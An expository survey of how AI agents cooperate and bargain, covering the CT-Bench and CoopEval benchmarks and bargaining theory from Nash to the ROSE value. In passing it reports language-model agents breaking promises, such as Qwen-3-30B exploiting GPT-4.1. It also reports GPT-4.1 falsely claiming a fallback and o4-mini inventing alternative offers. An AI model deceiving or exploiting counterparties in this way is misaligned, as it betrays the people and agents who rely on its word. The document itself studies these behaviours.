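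Contracts helped less than any other mechanism in a fifth game, the stag hunt, where the agents need only to coordinate. Cooperating is already the best response to a partner who cooperates, and mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 5. The average payoff was 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, and at least 4.7 with every other mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen did worst under contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues take as a sign that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

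### Promises and contracts on a board

In CoopEval, the agents choose from a short list of actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a problem closer to a business deal, in which one side often has to deliver before the other. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, each try to cross a 4-by-4 board of coloured tiles from one corner to the opposite one. To move onto a tile, a player must use up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has 2 green chips, one of which is needed for the final tile. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or 0 if it doesn't reach the goal. The shortest route takes six moves, so two players who each use six of their own chips get 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 each.

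Of the 80 boards, 20 are independent, meaning both players can finish with their own chips. Another 20 are mutually dependent, meaning each player needs exactly two chips from the other. The remaining 40 are asymmetric, meaning Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. The prompts list each player's best route and the chips it requires, so the agents don't have to work these out.

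In the main version of the game, players cannot hand over chips in advance. Instead they make Pay-for-Partner promises, such as "I will pay for one of your moves onto a red tile if you pay for one of mine onto a blue tile." When the time comes, the player who made the promise can refuse to pay. Before the first move, the players may also spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract, which can take one of three forms:

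- **Code.** The players agree which tiles each will pay for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must approve it. A program then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips gets a score of 0.
- **Natural language.** The players negotiate over the same kind of terms, but their conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at each move and decides whether the move is covered.
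- **Points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. A program transfers the points at the end, but the players still rely on ordinary promises for chips.

Wyse and colleagues ran six models: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. In the main experiment, each played against a copy of itself. The averages across all boards were:

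| Contract | Share of highest possible joint score | Both players finish | Promises broken | Agents agree on a contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% | n/a |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 30% | 92% |
| Natural language | 75% | 57% | 33% | 87% |
| Code | 89% | 79% | 29% | 80% |

Only the code contract made a substantial difference, mainly because it gave players access to important tiles without having to rely on promises. Players made 38% fewer promises under this contract, but broke them at nearly the same rate. The points contract gives each player a stake in the other's success but doesn't guarantee anyone a chip. GPT-4.1 agreed to a points contract in every game, yet both copies finished in only 46% of games, compared with 43% without a contract.

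On the mutually dependent boards, where cooperation mattered most, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a code contract and only 46% with a natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, or 1.3 per player, but each player needed 2. Agents had to arrange the rest through additional promises, and they accepted 1.4 of these per game with code but only 0.7 with natural language. When agents with a natural-language contract refused an additional deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for code. Agents with natural-language contracts seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete.

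It is less clear how much the judge contributed to this. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that it approved as covered by a natural-language contract and found 3 errors (0.26%). In each case, the judge had confused a tile with a nearby one. They did not check for moves that the judge wrongly rejected, which could leave a player stranded. The code contract guards against such errors by showing both players the judge's list before they accept it.

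### When the partner already keeps its word

The rate of broken promises varied widely between models. Without contracts, Haiku broke 1% of its promises, GPT-4.1 broke 23% and the smaller Qwen model, Qwen-3-30B, broke 94%. Some of these may be failures to plan, since a player that has run out of chips also counts as breaking its promise. Others are consistent with a clear incentive to break promises. On some boards, the last tiles before the goal all have the same colour, so one player can secure its own route and then refuse to help the other finish. At those tiles, players in control broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with a points contract, which gave them something to gain if the other player finished.

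Self-play cannot show what happens when a reliable agent plays with an unreliable one, so Wyse and colleagues ran 320 more games on the mutually dependent boards, pairing GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with Qwen-3-30B. The table gives the average scores with and without the code contract.

| Red and Blue | No contract (Red, Blue) | Code contract (Red, Blue) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku | 69.5, 60.5 | 60.0, 60.0 |
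| Haiku and GPT-4.1 | 63.0, 70.5 | 60.8, 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0, 8.0 | 54.0, 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5, 3.2 | 65.2, 48.5 |

With Qwen as Red, GPT-4.1 kept 34 of its 43 promises and Qwen kept 6 of 102. Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped helping. The code contract prevents this, and it raised their joint score from about 55 to 114. Qwen gained too, although it had been exploiting its partner.

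Between GPT-4.1 and Haiku, the contract lowered the joint score by 10 points or more. Without the contract, Haiku kept all of its promises and GPT-4.1 kept most of them, so enforcement could add little, but a badly drafted contract could still commit them to a worse plan. GPT-4.1 lost the most because it could no longer break some of its promises while Haiku kept all of its own.

Contracts also matter less when the players exchange chips on the spot. In a version of CT-Bench with immediate trades, the average joint score was 81% of the maximum without a contract and 84% with a code contract. This fits the theory, since players who swap immediately make no promises they could break. The natural-language contract reduced the score to 73%, again because agents with that contract traded less.

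Most models played each board only once under each type of contract. Wyse and colleagues repeated the games five times with GPT-4.1 and found the same ranking of contract types. However, the share of games in which both players finished shifted by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts.

### When one side does not need the other

On the asymmetric boards, Red can finish without a deal. Suppose Red can cross in six moves with its own chips, while Blue needs one red chip to do the same. Without a deal, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets 0. If Red uses one of its chips for Blue's move, Red ends with 65 and Blue with 75. The deal raises their combined score from 70 to 140, a surplus of 70, but Red loses 5 points, so it should agree only if it gets more than 5 in return.

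A points contract makes this simple. If Blue promises 10 points for finishing, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65, and both are better off than without a deal. A code contract can produce the same result, but only if Blue covers two of Red's moves. Red's original route has no blue tiles, so Red has to find a new route that crosses two blue tiles and negotiate the contract to match.

The models rarely made both players better off on asymmetric boards. They never did so without a contract, and did so on only 6% of these boards with code contracts, 9% with natural language contracts and 10% with points contracts. The code contract raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. In 49% of the code contracts on these boards, the two players paid for the same number of tiles. This seemingly fair exchange can leave Red no better off. In the example above, exchanging one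 tile for one gives Red a score of 70, which it could have had alone. A selfish Red has no reason to sign such a contract, but the models often did.

The models bargained harder with points. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding 20 points for helping Blue and settled for 18, while promising nothing in return. An ultimatum from Red on an asymmetric board was associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points. Red also did better when GPT-4.1 could see the other side's chips and best route, gaining a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden.

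Some of Red's success came from speaking first, which it did in every negotiation. Even on boards where neither side had a stronger position, Red secured about 60% of the points promised. The proposer in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem does far better, taking the whole gain, but the other agents there can only accept or refuse, while agents in CT-Bench can make counter-offers.

An agent can also get better terms by claiming a fallback it does not have. On one mutually dependent board, a copy of GPT-4.1 playing Blue falsely insisted that it could finish alone by a longer route, and demanded a green chip on top of the two red ones it needed. Red's instructions listed the chips that Blue lacked, but Red replied that Blue was right and added the green chip to its offer.

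## How two agents split a gain

A contract can enforce almost any division of a gain, so agents that can bind themselves still have to agree on one. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, Agent 1 can earn 20 alone, Agent 2 can earn 10 alone, and together they can earn 90. The surplus is 90 − 20 − 10 = 60. Both agents do better with a deal than without one if Agent 1 gets more than 20 and Agent 2 gets more than 10, which is true of every split of the 90 between (20, 70) and (80, 10).

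Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. They describe it by the set of payoffs the agents could reach together and the disagreement point, here (20, 10). Agents may try to shift the disagreement point with threats, but the theories below treat it as fixed.

### Three rules for dividing the surplus

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point:

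(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If Agent 1 gains g, Agent 2 gains 60 − g. The product g(60 − g) is largest when g is 30, so Agent 1 ends up with 50 and Agent 2 with 40.

Nash did not simply assume that the product was the right thing to maximise. He listed four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that no other rule meets them all:

- The deal is on the Pareto frontier.
- If the agents are in identical positions, they get identical payoffs.
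- Measuring an agent's utility in different units, or from a different zero point, does not change the deal.
- If the agents would choose a deal from a large set, they still choose it after some of the other deals become unavailable.

The proof is short if the agents can also use lotteries between deals. We can rescale their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1). No available deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that deal would have a product above 1. If every pair of payoffs adding up to 2 or less were available, the agents' positions would be identical, so the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The fourth condition implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the deals that are actually available.

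By the same argument, moving from the Nash solution to any other deal never raises one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

The egalitarian solution gives both agents the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. When the agents can pass money to each other, both solutions give the same split as Nash's. In the example, the egalitarian solution splits the surplus of 60 into 30 and 30. Either agent could gain at most the whole 60, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives each agent 30.

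The rules can differ when agents cannot compensate each other with money. In the last three cases below, the disagreement point is (0, 0).

| Available deals | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 to divide, with 20 and 10 if there is no deal | 50, 40 | 50, 40 | 50, 40 |
| 100 hours of computing time, of which Agent 2 can use at most 50 | 50, 50 | 66.7, 33.3 | 50, 50 |
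| (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and lotteries between them | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |
| The same deals plus (100, 70) | 100, 70 | 76.9, 76.9 | 76.9, 76.9 |

In the second case, the limit on what Agent 2 can use doesn't affect Nash's solution, because Agent 2 was not going to get more than 50 hours anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Agent 2 less because of the limit. Nash's solution is harder to defend in the last case, where a new deal becomes available and none disappears, yet Agent 2's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids this result, because under it Agent 2 never loses when Agent 1's best possible payoff stays the same and the new deals only improve what Agent 2 could get.

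The egalitarian solution has a different weakness. It depends on the units each agent uses to measure its gain. If two agents divide $101, and one counts its gain in dollars while the other counts in cents, the solution makes the two counts equal by giving the first agent $100 and the second $1. They could avoid this by both counting in dollars, but two agents with unrelated goals have no common unit.

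None of these rules is obviously the one that AI agents would adopt. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents that cannot communicate, and argues that Nash's solution could be a focal point, an outcome that each agent aims for because it expects the other to. For agents that trade in money, the choice between the three rules makes no difference.

### Bargaining by alternating offers

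Nash's conditions describe the deal but not the haggling that leads to it, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982. In his model, two agents take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1. If one rejects an offer, it makes the next proposal a round later. Each agent values later payoffs less, and its discount factor measures its patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now.

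Let x be the share that Agent 1 keeps when it proposes and y the share that Agent 2 keeps when it proposes. If Agent 2 rejects an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth d₂y now. Agent 1 therefore offers exactly that much and no more. Agent 2 reasons in the same way when it proposes, so

1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

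With discount factors of 0.9 for Agent 1 and 0.8 for Agent 2, Agent 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, of the gain if it makes the first offer. If Agent 2 makes the first offer, Agent 1 gets about 0.64. Either way, the agents agree in the first round, because each can work out what the other would accept. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium without empty threats.

The link to Nash's solution is easiest to see when both agents have the same discount factor d. Agent 1's proposal gives the agents x and dy, and Agent 2's proposal gives them dx and y. Both pairs have the same product, dxy, and Nash's solution, the split with the largest product, lies between them. As the agents make offers more quickly, less value is lost between rounds, so d approaches 1 and both proposals approach Nash's solution, which here is an equal split.

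If one agent is more patient, it keeps an advantage however quickly the agents exchange offers. With the discount factors above, Agent 1's share approaches 0.68 as the rounds get shorter, whoever makes the first offer. Nash's solution gives the same split if we raise Agent 1's gain to the power 0.68 and Agent 2's to the power 0.32 before multiplying them. Software can exchange offers in seconds, so making the first offer should give a perfectly rational AI agent almost no advantage, although it did seem to help the language models in CT-Bench.

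In Rubinstein's model, the split also depends on what the disagreement point stands for. Suppose two equally patient agents can make 90 together and exchange offers quickly. If 20 and 10 are what they earn while the talks continue, they agree on 50 and 40. But if 20 and 10 are what they would get by leaving for good, they agree on 45 each, because Agent 1 has no reason to leave for 20 when it can get 45 by staying. If Agent 1 could get 60 by leaving, it would get 60 in the agreement and Agent 2 would get 30. So when an AI agent reports a fallback of 20, the other side can't apply Nash's formula until it knows whether the agent earns the 20 during the talks or only by leaving.

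### When each side hides what a deal is worth

Rubinstein's agents agree at once because each knows how much the other values a deal. In most real negotiations, the buyer wants to understate how much it values the goods, and the seller wants to exaggerate its costs.

Suppose a seller knows its own cost and a buyer knows its own value, but neither knows the other's. Suppose the possible costs and values also overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can then guarantee a trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, provided that both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money.

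If a buyer's reported value affects the price it pays, the buyer will report a low value. To prevent this, the buyer's price can depend only on the seller's cost. For the same reason, the price the seller receives can depend only on the buyer's value. If the value is 90 and the cost is 70, the buyer pays 70 and the seller receives 90, so somebody else has to supply the missing 20. Other efficient procedures that give both sides a reason to report honestly need at least as large a subsidy on average, unless they leave some buyers or sellers worse off than if they had not taken part.

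In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the two sides traded whenever the value was higher, their average joint gain would be 16.7. The best possible procedure achieves 27/32 of this, or about 14.1. Under that procedure, they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25.

A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer names two thirds of its value plus 8⅓, and the seller names two thirds of its cost plus 25. A buyer with a value of 90 then names 68.3 and a seller with a cost of 70 names 71.7, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20. Across all cases, the two sides trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the missed trades are the less valuable ones, so they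 lose only about 16% of the possible gain.

Enforcement does not help here, since neither side breaks a promise. The power to commit can even increase the waste. If the seller can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it price, its best choice is halfway between its cost and 100. The seller's average gain then rises from 7.0 to 8.3, but the two sides together get only three quarters of the possible gains.

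### Whether agents can escape by disclosing information

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each side can lie about what a deal is worth to it. An agent that can show another its code and data might be able to prove that it is telling the truth. Sometimes the option of proving their values leads even buyers who would rather hide them to reveal them, which economists call unravelling. A buyer with a low value benefits from proving it, because the seller will then ask for a lower price. The seller can infer that a silent buyer has a higher value, so the buyer with the next-lowest value also does better to prove it, and so on. In the end, only the buyers with the highest values stay silent, and the seller can infer that their values are high.

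Unravelling can fail if an agent cannot prove one fact without exposing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the published version of the work on conditional revelation mentioned earlier, gives an example with two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 makes a single offer, and if Country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which Country 1 could then attack.

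Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and Country 2 wins a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong Country 2 expects 60 from a war and a weak one expects 20. If Country 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that Country 2 is strong, it does best by offering 20. A weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, so Country 1 gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 on average. Offering 60 would avoid war but leave Country 1 with only 40.

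A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by proving its strength, but Country 1 would then offer it 60, which is what Country 2 expects to get from fighting. Country 2 would gain nothing and expose its weak point, so it stays silent. Together, the two countries lose 20 from the war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that discloses information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. For example, Country 2 could commit to admit inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offer a strong Country 2 at least 65 and not to attack the weak point. Country 2 would then get 65 instead of 60, and Country 1 would get 35 instead of 20. They prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, including efficient ones, if each agent gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it and keep their own information secret.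 This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result because these agents can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

They also describe a program for this purpose, based on ϵGroundedFairBot, which usually simulates its opponent and occasionally cooperates outright. Their version applies this method to disclosure as well as actions. It is slightly exploitable. If it cooperates outright 1% of the time, an opponent could gain up to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

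DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency this requires. An agent might show faked code, and if it shows its real code, the other side might read its secrets before agreeing to any conditions. They suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would inspect each other and report only the information both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. Developers might also have to coordinate in advance, since independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments.

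A commercial agent's code may prove that its owner told it to pay no more than 70, but the owner may have chosen that limit as a bluff and be willing to pay 90. For the theorem not to apply, the owner would have to disclose its own value in a way the seller could check. This seems feasible for a cost that appears in audited accounts, but less so for a company's estimate of what a data set will be worth to it.

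### When the agents disagree about what is fair

Even agents with no secrets can fail to agree if they have different ideas of a reasonable deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simple game in which two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything.

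An agent that maximises the total chooses B, which gives 5, over S, which gives 4. An agent that maximises the worse-off side's payoff chooses S. A shared coin flip between B and S gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises Nash's product. All three choices follow from impartial principles. But if one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to maximise the worse-off side's payoff, the agents will choose differently and both get 0.

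Stastny and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning to follow such principles. In their more complex test, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They have to pick up some coins together, and these benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also pick up certain coins alone. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total, but a more equal division requires the favoured agent to let the other collect some coins alone. On a scale from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under one of the two principles), two agents that both aimed for the highest total scored 0.82, and two that both disliked inequality scored 0.95. Pairs with different principles scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed, probably because each agent's principle favoured itself in the first arrangement and the other agent in the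 second.

In this game the agents also punished partners they believed to be cheating, and sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several principles of fairness. When such an agent notices its partner following another principle on its list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the worst pair, making one agent accept several principles raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

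However, a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. If an agent accepts both principles and its partner accepts only one, both follow the partner's. So each developer has a reason to make its agent stubborn, although two stubborn agents may get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable, because if neither agent can be exploited, each gets at most what the other's principle would give it. In the game with B and S, these limits are 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second, which is worse for both than the coin flip.

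Agents might avoid the conflict if one deal stands out to both. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players, without communicating, each choose which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value; otherwise, each loses a fifth of it. Paired with recorded choices by human players, the open model GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 on average, while the humans earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned 28.5, but the humans paired with it earned 18.8. The larger model's choices evidently fitted better with the humans' idea of who should get each disk.

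Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, has proposed a way for agents to disagree about fairness without losing every deal. An agent should accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side does not profit from making it. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and the responder thinks 50 each is fair. If the proposer offers 40 and keeps 60, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it would have done better to offer 50.

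| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average payoff, just under |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 5/6 | 33.3 |
| 30 | 70 | 5/7 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 90 | 5/9 | 5.6 |

An agent that refused every offer below 50 would also remove the incentive to make unfair offers, but it would get nothing from a proposer that honestly believed 60 to 40 was fair. An agent that accepted everything would invite offers of 1. Yudkowsky's rule keeps most of the gain when the two agents honestly disagree about what is fair, and it gives neither a reason to exaggerate its claim.

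The rule protects only the agents that use it. If the responder insists that 60 is its fair share, a proposer that maximises its own payoff will give it 60, because the responder would reject any lower offer often enough to leave the proposer with less than 40 on average. A proposer that believes in an equal split can protect itself by agreeing to the 60 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise refusing to deal.

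The rule also depends on commitment. After a refusal, both agents would still gain by trying again, and if they can, the proposer loses very little by being refused. The responder therefore has to bind itself to refuse a deal worth 40 if a random draw, which the proposer can check, comes out that way. The responder also needs to know how much the proposer would keep. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's value cannot calculate the right probability of refusal, so private information undermines this remedy too.

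### How language models bargain with each other

Language models usually reach a deal but can take a long time. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew the demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller that did not. The instructions gave both sides the profit formulas, the probabilities and the discount factors, but no strategy. Liang and Xu compared the results with an equilibrium calculated for the same game.

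The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit before the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. With the experiment's discount factors, the delay cost 21% to 34% of the highest possible profit. The equilibrium already allows for the buyer's private information, so the extra rounds come from how the models bargain. The loss would be much smaller for real agents that can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test.

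More capable models were better at finding profitable deals. The strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible profit before discounting, compared with 91.0% for the weakest, but took an average of 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A program that checks whether a contract is profitable before the agent signs would prevent these losses.

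Capability was a poorer predictor of who got the larger share. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when selling to models from other companies. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did have an advantage. When buying from GPT-5.2, another GPT-5.2 got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Anthropic found a similar advantage for stronger models in Project Deal, in which agents running on different versions of Claude traded employees' personal belongings.

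Patience had the largest influence on the split, as Rubinstein's model would suggest. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. A company can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the company really is, a choice that Rubinstein's bargainers do not have. The best setting depended on the agent's model and on whether the agent was buying or selling, so telling every agent to be patient is not a reliable strategy.

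Other experiments suggest that instructions matter. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition of 182,812 negotiations between agents prompted by 286 people and, according to Liang and Xu, found that the strategy in the prompt was a central influence on the results. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) tested the models of 2025 and found that buyers did worse when the seller had a monopoly, as one would expect when they have no good alternative. Most models also reached deals more often with opponents from the same series, perhaps because they had similar ideas of a reasonable price.

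The price a model treats as reasonable may have little to do with its bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested four small OpenAI models and found that they tended to favour either the buyer or the seller whatever the circumstances. GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured buyers, and GPT-4.1-nano favoured sellers. Some models, o4-mini most of all, also invented alternative offers to strengthen their position, much as GPT-4.1 claimed a false fallback in CT-Bench.

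## Threats and how they change the split

The bargaining rules in the previous section take the disagreement point as given. But an agent that can make binding commitments can often choose what will happen if the talks fail, and it may get a better deal by choosing an outcome the other side badly wants to avoid.

Suppose Bob is an AI agent that controls a reservoir, and Alice is an AI agent that runs a factory downstream. Bob decides how to release the water, while Alice can only decide whether to pay him. Their yearly profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

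| Bob's choice | Alice | Bob | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release the water steadily | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Release it when electricity prices peak | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Flood the factory | −40 | 20 | −20 |

Steady release has the highest total, so the agents should agree on it and use a payment to settle the split. If they don't agree, Bob will follow the electricity price, which makes the disagreement point (10, 40). Splitting the surplus of 30 equally gives Alice 25 and Bob 55.

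Suppose Bob first binds himself to flood the factory unless Alice accepts his terms. The disagreement point becomes (−40, 20) and the surplus becomes 100, so an equal split gives Alice 10 and Bob 70. The threat lowers Bob's fallback by 20 and Alice's by 50, and Bob gains half the difference. He needs the commitment because Alice would otherwise know that, if talks failed, he would rather earn 40 than flood her factory and earn 20.

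### The coco value

In 1953, John Nash extended his bargaining model to let both agents choose threats. Each binds itself to an action that it will take if the talks fail, and then they bargain from the resulting disagreement point. If M is the highest joint total and the agents can pay each other, Agent 1 gets

½(M + d₁ − d₂).

The threats don't affect M, so Agent 1 wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and Agent 2 wants it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a single value if the players can randomise. One side can guarantee itself that value on average, and the other can prevent it from getting more.

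Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed this idea in 2013 as the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. If w is the value of the zero-sum game over the difference in payoffs, the agents get

½M + ½w and ½M − ½w.

In the reservoir example, only Bob acts, so w is the largest lead he can get over Alice. If he floods the factory, he gets 20 and she gets −40, a lead of 60. The split is therefore 40 + 30 = 70 for him and 40 − 30 = 10 for her. If he couldn't flood the factory, his largest lead would be 30, and the split would be 55 for him and 25 for her.

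The coco value wastes nothing, and an agent never does worse under it by gaining an option. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a decomposition similar to the coco value's to bargaining problems, and shows that Nash's original solution is the only one that satisfies the resulting condition and does not depend on the units in which agents measure utility.

But the coco value also rewards agents for finding worse things to do to each other. If the flood cost Alice 400 instead of 40, Bob would receive 250 and Alice would lose 170 overall. In theory, neither agent carries out its threat, because both know all the payoffs and always reach a deal.

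### The ROSE value when one side acts

In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value. When only Bob can act, it gives him what he could earn by pursuing his own interest and gives Alice the rest of the highest total they could earn together. Bob could earn at most 40 this way, so he gets 40 and Alice gets 80 − 40 = 40. She pays him 10 to release the water steadily. The split is the same whether or not he can flood the factory.

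Diffractor proves that this is the only split that meets five conditions:

- No agent gets less than it can guarantee itself.
- The agents do not waste any of the highest joint total.
- Giving Bob a duplicate of something he can already do changes nothing.
- Bob never does worse by gaining an option.
- Giving Bob a free power to destroy either side's payoff changes nothing.

To see why, start with a different game in which Bob has only two options, steady release and a new one that pays 40 to each agent. Bob can guarantee himself 40 by choosing the new option, and Alice gets at least 40 whatever he does. Their highest possible total is 80, so each must get exactly 40.

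If Bob next gets a free power to destroy any amount of either agent's payoff, the split stays the same by the last condition. Then adding the two options missing from the original game doesn't change the split either, because they duplicate outcomes Bob can already produce. He can produce (10, 40) by choosing (40, 40) and destroying 30 of Alice's payoff, and he can produce (−40, 20) in a similar way.

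Finally, removing the power to destroy and the (40, 40) option leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he gets at most 40. But he can still guarantee himself 40 by following the electricity price, so he gets exactly 40. Alice gets the other 40 because no value is wasted.

The coco value violates the last condition. One compromise is to ignore the flood and split the surplus equally from what Bob would do in his own interest, which gives Alice 25 and Bob 55. Under this rule, a tiny change in Bob's options can greatly change the split. Suppose he had a fourth option that gave Alice 30 and him 39.9. He would still prefer to follow the electricity price, so he would still get 55 in the deal. If the new option gave him 40.1 instead, it would become his fallback, and his share would drop to about 45. Under the ROSE value, the same change would raise his share from 40 to 40.1.

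### The ROSE value when both sides act

For two agents that can both act, Diffractor asks how much each could extract by committing first. Suppose Alice commits to an action. She can then pay Bob just enough to choose the reply with the highest total instead of the reply that is best for him. She keeps that total minus Bob's best payoff. Call the most she can get in this way E₁, and call the corresponding amount for Bob E₂. Alice's ROSE value is

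½M + ½(E₁ − E₂),

and Bob's is the same with E₁ and E₂ swapped. This is what they would get on average if a coin flip decided who committed first, with the other agent receiving the rest of M.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If Alice commits to defecting, the highest total is 3, which requires Bob to cooperate. He could get 1 by defecting, so Alice can extract 3 − 1 = 2. If she commits to cooperating, the highest total is 4, but Bob could get 3 by defecting, so she can extract only 4 − 3 = 1. Bob is in the same position, so each gets 2.

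Bob now gets an extra action, sabotage, which works like defecting but also destroys 6 of Alice's payoff. His largest guaranteed lead over her rises from 0 to 6, so the coco value moves from 2 each to 5 for Bob and −1 for Alice. The ROSE value stays at 2 each because sabotage takes 6 off both the highest total and the payoff Alice could get by acting for herself. The difference between them, which is what Bob can extract, does not change.

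Under the ROSE value, unlike the coco value, gaining an option can leave an agent worse off. Diffractor's proof covers only the case where one side acts. It can be adapted to the case where both sides act, but Diffractor finds the conditions this requires less convincing.

The obvious extension to three or more agents treats every group and its opponents as two players, then divides the total with the Shapley value, which the next section explains. This fails, as Diffractor's counterexample shows. A bomb shares a house with several people. The bomb is an agent that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. The formula gives it a payoff close to −1, so it would rather explode, even though its housemates would willingly give it 1 not to. The repaired version is random-order surplus extraction (ROSE). It puts all the agents in a random order, lets each extract surplus from those after it,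 and averages the results over all orders. Every agent then gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

### Where the ROSE value falls short

Diffractor acknowledges that some threats still work. The ROSE value doesn't change if one agent can inflict the same harm on the other whatever the other does, but it can change if the first agent threatens harm only if the other refuses a demand.

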